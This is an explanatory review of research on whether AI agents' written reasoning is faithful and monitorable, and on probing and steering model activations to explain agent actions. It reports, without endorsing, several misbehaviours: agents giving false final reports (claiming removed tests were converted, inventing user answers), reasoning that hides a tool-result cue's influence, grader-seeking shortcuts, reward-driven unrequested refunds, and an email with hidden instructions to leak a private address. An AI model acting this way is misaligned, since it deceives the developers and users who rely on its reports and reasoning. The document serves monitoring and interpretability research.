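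An agent's written reasoning can pass one kind of test and fail another. If the support agent copies $40 from a leftover note but writes out a correct calculation, its reasoning passes the process test but doesn't mention the note. Reasoning can also be useful to a judge without being faithful, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates monitorability (whether a reader can use the reasoning to detect dangerous actions) from faithfulness and from agreement between the reasoning and the final output.

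The source of an influence also matters, and agents get most of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model received a cue about the user's views, then answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

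If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to follow it, then the share that follow it without saying so is

U = F(1 − V)

U was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. V was lower for raw material than for summaries in every model. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in U in seven models, in four of them mainly because U rose for user messages.

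The weak point is the check that the cue changed the answer. F was between 0.43 and 0.58. Each question has equal numbers of cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match half of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model had already taken a firm position without a cue, but each comparison relied on a single uncued answer. If cues in tool results have less influence, more of the matches will be coincidences, and it would be accurate for the reasoning to leave out the cue. This could explain part of the gap.

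### When the task needs written reasoning

A model's written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a refund involves three orders, a discount and two policy exceptions, and the model can't calculate the amount internally, the calculation has to appear somewhere in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* applies this argument to dangerous actions that require reasoning. The argument fails if the model writes its reasoning in a form that nobody can read.

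An agent can copy $40 from a leftover note without writing any reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore be least informative about the simplest shortcuts, which are among the things a developer most wants to find. A shortcut that takes planning, such as searching the machine for the grader's files, is more likely to appear there.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, explain the mixed evidence in a similar way. Training shapes the reasoning text to help produce an output that earns a high reward. Information that only an outside reader needs may disappear, because the reward doesn't depend on it. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, a judge rated the reasoning less complete and readable, as they expected, but the drop was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on one set of science questions.

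The results of Gema and colleagues fit this explanation, since a model can take a side on a question of opinion without much reasoning. They had a judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed the cue, with and without seeing the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised the judge's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no measurable amount when the cue was in a tool result.

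In real sessions, an agent's reasoning sometimes contradicts a false final report and sometimes agrees with it. In one of Zhang's cases, the agent mentioned in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but wrote in its final report that the tests had been converted. A developer who read the reasoning would have caught this. In the case of the sixteen empty answers, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice after each one, so the reasoning agreed with the final report and both were false. Only the tool results showed that the user had never answered.

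### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

Researchers can also compare an agent's reasoning with the evidence it has collected. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds.

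Agents did well on guided procedures, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks. To find out why, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain. They estimated ability from the answers with

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, along with the domain, the scope of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

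Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. The 1.5% figure is weak support for this, because their two scaffolds both ran the model in a simple loop and differed only in how the model expressed its tool calls. It is therefore little evidence about the effect of planners, checkers or memory. The 41.4% figure comes from only three models, so other differences between them could be mistaken for differences in reasoning ability.

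To study how the agents used evidence, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of transcripts and had it label operations such as stating a hypothesis, running a test, gathering evidence or updating a belief. The model then linked related operations. A result with no link to later reasoning counts as ignored evidence.

| Pattern | Share of labelled transcripts |
|---|---|
| Agent gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
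| Agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence in 82% of transcripts for procedural tasks and 60% for hypothesis-driven ones, although they did better on the procedural tasks. Ignoring a result may often be harmless in procedural tasks, for instance when a tool only confirms that it has converted a file. Never updating a belief is also reasonable when the first belief was right. It would help to compare how often runs with and without ignored evidence failed on the same task.

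Another experiment tested whether agents would do better if they started from part of an earlier run. The researchers replayed the first one or two steps of a successful run, or all but the last one or two, and let the agent continue. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate above the baseline, while steps from failed runs had little effect. On hypothesis-driven tasks and on planning chemical syntheses, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole successful run.

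Ríos-García and colleagues treat this as an extreme form of scaffolding that still fails to fix the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the early steps of a hard task are often obvious. If every agent starts by requesting the same spectrum, supplying it doesn't change the agent's chance of success. But a nearly complete run may contain most of the answer. The experiment measured success rates, so it does not directly show whether the agents used evidence better.

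The labels have weaknesses too. Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. People checked a sample of 25 transcripts and agreed with the judge 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the finding of ignored evidence depends on missing links, so small errors can add up. Suppose an agent uses all ten of its results, the judge misses each link 5% of the time, and one missing link is enough to mark the transcript. The judge would then report ignored evidence in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such runs.

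The researchers labelled only transcripts from the scaffold that has the model write out its reasoning. The labels therefore can't support their claim that these habits persist across scaffolds. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that such a process can't justify the result it produces. That is reasonable, but other evidence can still justify the result. If an agent guesses a molecule's structure and a chemist later confirms it, the structure is well supported. The process matters more for results that nobody will check and for predicting how the agent will do on new problems.

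The hardest problem is that a model may use evidence without writing about it. Suppose the support agent looks up the kettle order, sees that the kettle arrived 12 days ago, and issues the refund without mentioning the date. A judge would mark the date as ignored. The developer can test this by changing the arrival date to 45 days ago, which is past the 30-day limit, and replaying the run from that point. If the agent refuses the refund, it was using the date.

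## Looking inside the model for what drove an action

Changing the kettle's arrival date and replaying the run can show that the support agent used the date, but not how the model turned it into a refund. Researchers study that through the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each vector has 2,880 numbers. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, so researchers need tools to interpret the vectors and test their effects.

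### Reading activations and changing them

A probe, the kind of classifier that picked out faulty steps from a judge model's activations, can test for any fact that somebody can label. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the support agent's model registers that an order is past the 30-day limit. The developer records the activation vector h just before the agent acts on many tickets, labels each ticket, and fits weights w and a constant b in

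p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. If p is accurate on new tickets, the activations contain information about the deadline. That doesn't show that the model uses it. The date is in the prompt, and the model may carry it along without letting it affect the refund. The probe might also rely on something that merely accompanies late orders, such as longer messages.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, for example 64 out of 131,072. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation. The dictionary also reflects the text used to train it, which may contain few agent runs.

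Showing that the model uses a piece of information takes an intervention. Steering adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and v is often the average difference in activations between two kinds of cases, such as early and late orders. Activation patching instead replaces some activations with those from another input. If v changes the behaviour as predicted, and a random vector of the same size has little effect, the direction of v influences the behaviour. A large α can also make the model's output worse overall, so researchers need to count how many correct actions it makes wrong.

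### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so planning helps. A network called DRC learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. It solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. But complex rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour, so researchers couldn't tell from its scores whether it was planning.

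Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, answered the question by looking for a plan in the network's activations. They guessed that, for each square, the network stores the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The activations form a grid like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe that reads one square in one layer needs only 160 weights (32 × 5).

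These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. The comparison is needed because a powerful enough probe could work out the moves on its own. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and they matched the later moves better after the network had spent extra time on the position.

The plan could still have been a by-product with no effect on the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

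| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. Their success rates also varied greatly between sets. The evidence is therefore weakest for the box's route in layer 1 and very strong for the player's route in layer 3.

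A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of how the network forms its plan. The network's weights extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route is blocked, the obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative route form.

Sokoban suits this kind of work unusually well because the researchers knew the rules, could guess what a plan would look like, and knew where in the network to look for each square. Nobody has comparable knowledge for a language model handling refunds.

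### Probes for tool need and risk

Work on language-model agents has often focused on the narrower decision of whether to call a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained one probe to predict whether the next step requires a tool and another to predict whether the call is low, medium or high risk. For example, looking up a price is low risk and sending an email is high risk. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each step, converted them into sparse autoencoder features, and trained the probes on those features. For comparison, they trained other probes on the raw activations.

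| Accuracy on new steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

About half the steps required a tool, so the first probe performs well above chance. The risk figures are less impressive, because always answering "low" would have been right on 88.8% and 86.7% of the steps used to test the feature-based probes. Those probes did find about 70% of the high-risk calls, while always answering "low" would have found none.

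Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of the features because an auditor can inspect them. But the top features for tool need in GPT-OSS have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These labels seem to describe the subject of the text more than a decision to use a tool.

The labels for whether a tool was needed came from the dataset rather than the tested model's behavior, so the probe can flag calls that the model fails to make. GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the required calls, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these, or roughly 258. At its usual false-alarm rate of 23%, it would also have flagged about 200 steps where the model was right not to call a tool.

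The probe's success on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, is doubtful. Without retraining, the GPT-OSS probe was right on 87.7% of steps. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater report for the agents imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so a probe that always predicted a tool would have done just as well.

Tatsat and Shater also set the ten most important features to zero, which flipped the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on 4 of 10 steps. They acknowledge that this test can't show that the features influence whether the model calls a tool, because it changed only the probe's input and not the model's own computation.

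### A direction that controls tool calls

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the model. When Qwen3-8B calls a tool without reasoning first, its response opens with a special marker, so the decision depends on one token. Changing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", often switches the model from calling a tool to answering in text. The researchers collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb and produced this switch, and kept 200 for testing.

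They first patched activations from "write" prompts into "discuss" prompts, one layer and position at a time. Patching layer 24 at the last token of the prompt produced a tool call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two types of prompt over the other 300 pairs to get a single vector. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

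Because the researchers had kept only pairs in which one verb made the difference, these figures overstate how well the vector controls ordinary requests. They also tested it in long customer-service runs from τ²-bench, with up to about 15,700 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same size suppressed 1.5% of calls and produced none. The vector clearly influences tool calls in realistic runs, but the model still made most of its calls when the vector was subtracted.

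The scaffold's format template, the text that shows the model how to write a tool call, makes the model much more likely to make one. With the full scaffold, the average probability of a call was 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for a "discuss" request. Without the template, both probabilities were close to zero, and with the template alone, both exceeded 99%. Gong and colleagues conclude that verbs such as "discuss" mainly suppress a tendency that the scaffold has already created. When they switched off the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression, the model called a tool on 25.5% of "discuss" prompts, so something else must also prevent calls on the other prompts.

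A developer could find the template's effect by ordinary ablation. Examining the activations also helps explain where the request's wording takes effect. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models, though Granite-3.3-8B's suppressed only 35.5% of calls on requests without an explicit action verb. These findings don't show whether a model picks the right tool or fills in the right amount.

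Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but they may already have decided what to do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. Steering at full strength flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering, while a vector for an unrelated decision flipped none.

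In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the model's only tool was for setting the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it set the volume to 100 and wrote reasoning to justify this, a clear example of unfaithful reasoning. But the experiment doesn't prove that models decide before they reason. Some decisions are predictable because the prompt makes the answer obvious, and the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning.

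### Information that is easy to read and hard to control

A signal that a probe can read can't always be used to change the model's behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others from the activations on the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning.

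Steering at the same place with a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations on those 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Editing the text worked far better. Even where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, adding a sentence to the reasoning that recommended its second choice made it switch in 62.5% of cases.

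Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information, since they tried only certain edits. The comparison is also mismatched, because the probe predicted how firm the preference was, while the steering tried to change which move the model preferred. The best place to read the firmness of a preference may be the wrong place to change the preferred move.

### Tracing one action back through the run

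Because text has a strong effect, another approach is to look for the earlier passage that made an action likely. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this agentic attribution in *The Why Behind the Action*. They illustrate it with an agent that issues a refund when a customer has only asked about a delayed parcel. The customer may be pleased, so nothing marks the run as a failure. The agent issues the refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high scores.

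The method has five steps:

1. Split the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action, such as a user message, a retrieved memory, a tool result or a thought.
2. Choose the action a to explain, and show the model the components one at a time. After each, calculate the log-probability that the model would produce exactly that action: ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ).
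3. Score each component by the gain it brings: gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.
4. Split the highest-scoring components into sentences. For each sentence, measure how far the log-probability of the action falls when that sentence is missing (the drop), and how the log-probability given that sentence alone compares with the one given the full context (the hold).
5. Add the two numbers and rank the sentences. A high drop means that the sentence was needed, and a high hold means that it was nearly enough by itself.

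For the invented agent's $40 refund, the third step might give these results:

| Component revealed | Probability of the $40 refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 1% | |
| Refund policy | 2% | 0.69 |
| Order record | 60% | 3.40 |
| Invoice | 62% | 0.03 |
| Agent's thought: "refund $40" | 99% | 0.47 |

The order record rightly scores highest, and the invoice scores almost zero because it only repeats the price. The policy scores higher than the thought, even though the policy raised the probability by only one percentage point, because the score is logarithmic and so depends on the ratio between probabilities. If a thought gets most of the credit, the developer can treat that thought as the action to explain and repeat the method on everything before it.

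Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an email contained hidden instructions to send the user's private address to a stranger, and the method correctly picked them out. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only sentences that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, versus 81.25% for deleting one sentence at a time. Those percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the advantage may be only two cases.

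The score covers only sentences within components that the method already selected, so it doesn't test the selection of components. It also measures agreement with human readers, who can miss a cause that isn't obvious from the text. Replaying the run without the top-ranked sentence would be a stronger test. The method aims to find "internal drivers", but it uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so it can identify text that made an action more likely but not the computation that connected the text to the action.

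### Web agents that invent page elements

In a longer run, even a simple mistake can be hard to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents that try to use buttons and boxes that don't exist. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a summary of a live web page and a list of available actions to choose from. Across 300 runs, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there, though it could have clicked "Shop".

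Standard tools partly explained this. Before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether it would invent an element, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Decoding the later layers into words showed the model settling on generic labels such as "Search" or "Find", which suggests it had chosen a familiar strategy without checking that the page allowed it.

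The 85% is probably optimistic, because it comes from only 41 cases (35 corrected) and is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. The same vector corrected only 58% when Aghzal and colleagues presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The vector therefore seems to represent the prompt's layout as well as the mistake.

Other attempts to find the mechanism were less successful:

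- Strengthening some parts of the network and weakening others corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying single layers did cause errors, but these were often garbled text, unlike the model's usual plausible inventions.
- The sparse autoencoder features that best separated invented from valid actions were mostly unrelated to the behaviour. The autoencoder came from earlier work and had not been trained on these runs.
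- Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice of "Search", but not which property of the list was responsible.
- Removing the valid action that the model had chosen led it to invent one in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, so their activations were no longer comparable.

A developer could catch the mistake without any of these tools, because an invented element isn't on the list and a simple program can reject it. The case is useful because researchers know exactly when the fault occurs, and they still couldn't explain it with most of their tools.

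One reason is that the cause may lie outside the step under study. The prompt also contained the agent's thoughts and actions from up to three earlier steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, and the model could copy it from that history even when the researchers corrupted the list. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the work by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, points out that several properly executed steps can follow a wrong decision before its effects appear. The outcome also depends on the environment, since the same choice of "Search" succeeds on a page that has a search box.

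Suppose the support agent looks up the kettle order and the tool returns another customer's order for $46. The agent writes itself a note, "refund due: $46", and sends the money ten steps later. Patching at the final step might trace the figure to the note, but the model may have copied it correctly. The error came from the tool's result, so the developer has to trace the figure back through the transcript and then replay the run with the correct customer's order.

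### Closed models, long runs and ordinary code

Many developers can't use these methods because their model provider returns text but no activations. *REVEAL* (2026) offers a partial workaround. It runs transcripts from leading models through an open model and uses the resulting activations to derive steering vectors for a model whose internals are accessible. This might improve the steered model, but the activations show how the open model processes the transcript, not what happened inside the closed model that produced it.

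Storing activations also takes a lot of space. gpt-oss-20b produces 2,880 numbers per token in each of its 24 layers, which at two bytes each comes to about 138 kilobytes per token. A run of 15,000 tokens would take about 2 gigabytes, and a run of a million tokens would take about 138 gigabytes. The developer can save space by storing activations at only a few positions, such as the last token before each action, but has to choose them in advance. It is often better to save the exact text and run it through the same model again when a question arises, which uses computation instead of storage.

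A system with several models needs separate probes and vectors for each one. Gong and colleagues had to estimate a new vector for every model, and the vector's layer ranged from 24 to 35 across models. If the support agent's planner and checker use different models, a probe for one won't work on the other. The only link between their activations is the text they exchange.

The scaffold's ordinary code has no activations to probe. If that code cuts the refund policy out of a long conversation, a probe on the model may show that information about the policy is missing, but not that the code removed it. The developer can find the cause by comparing what the policy search returned with what the model received.
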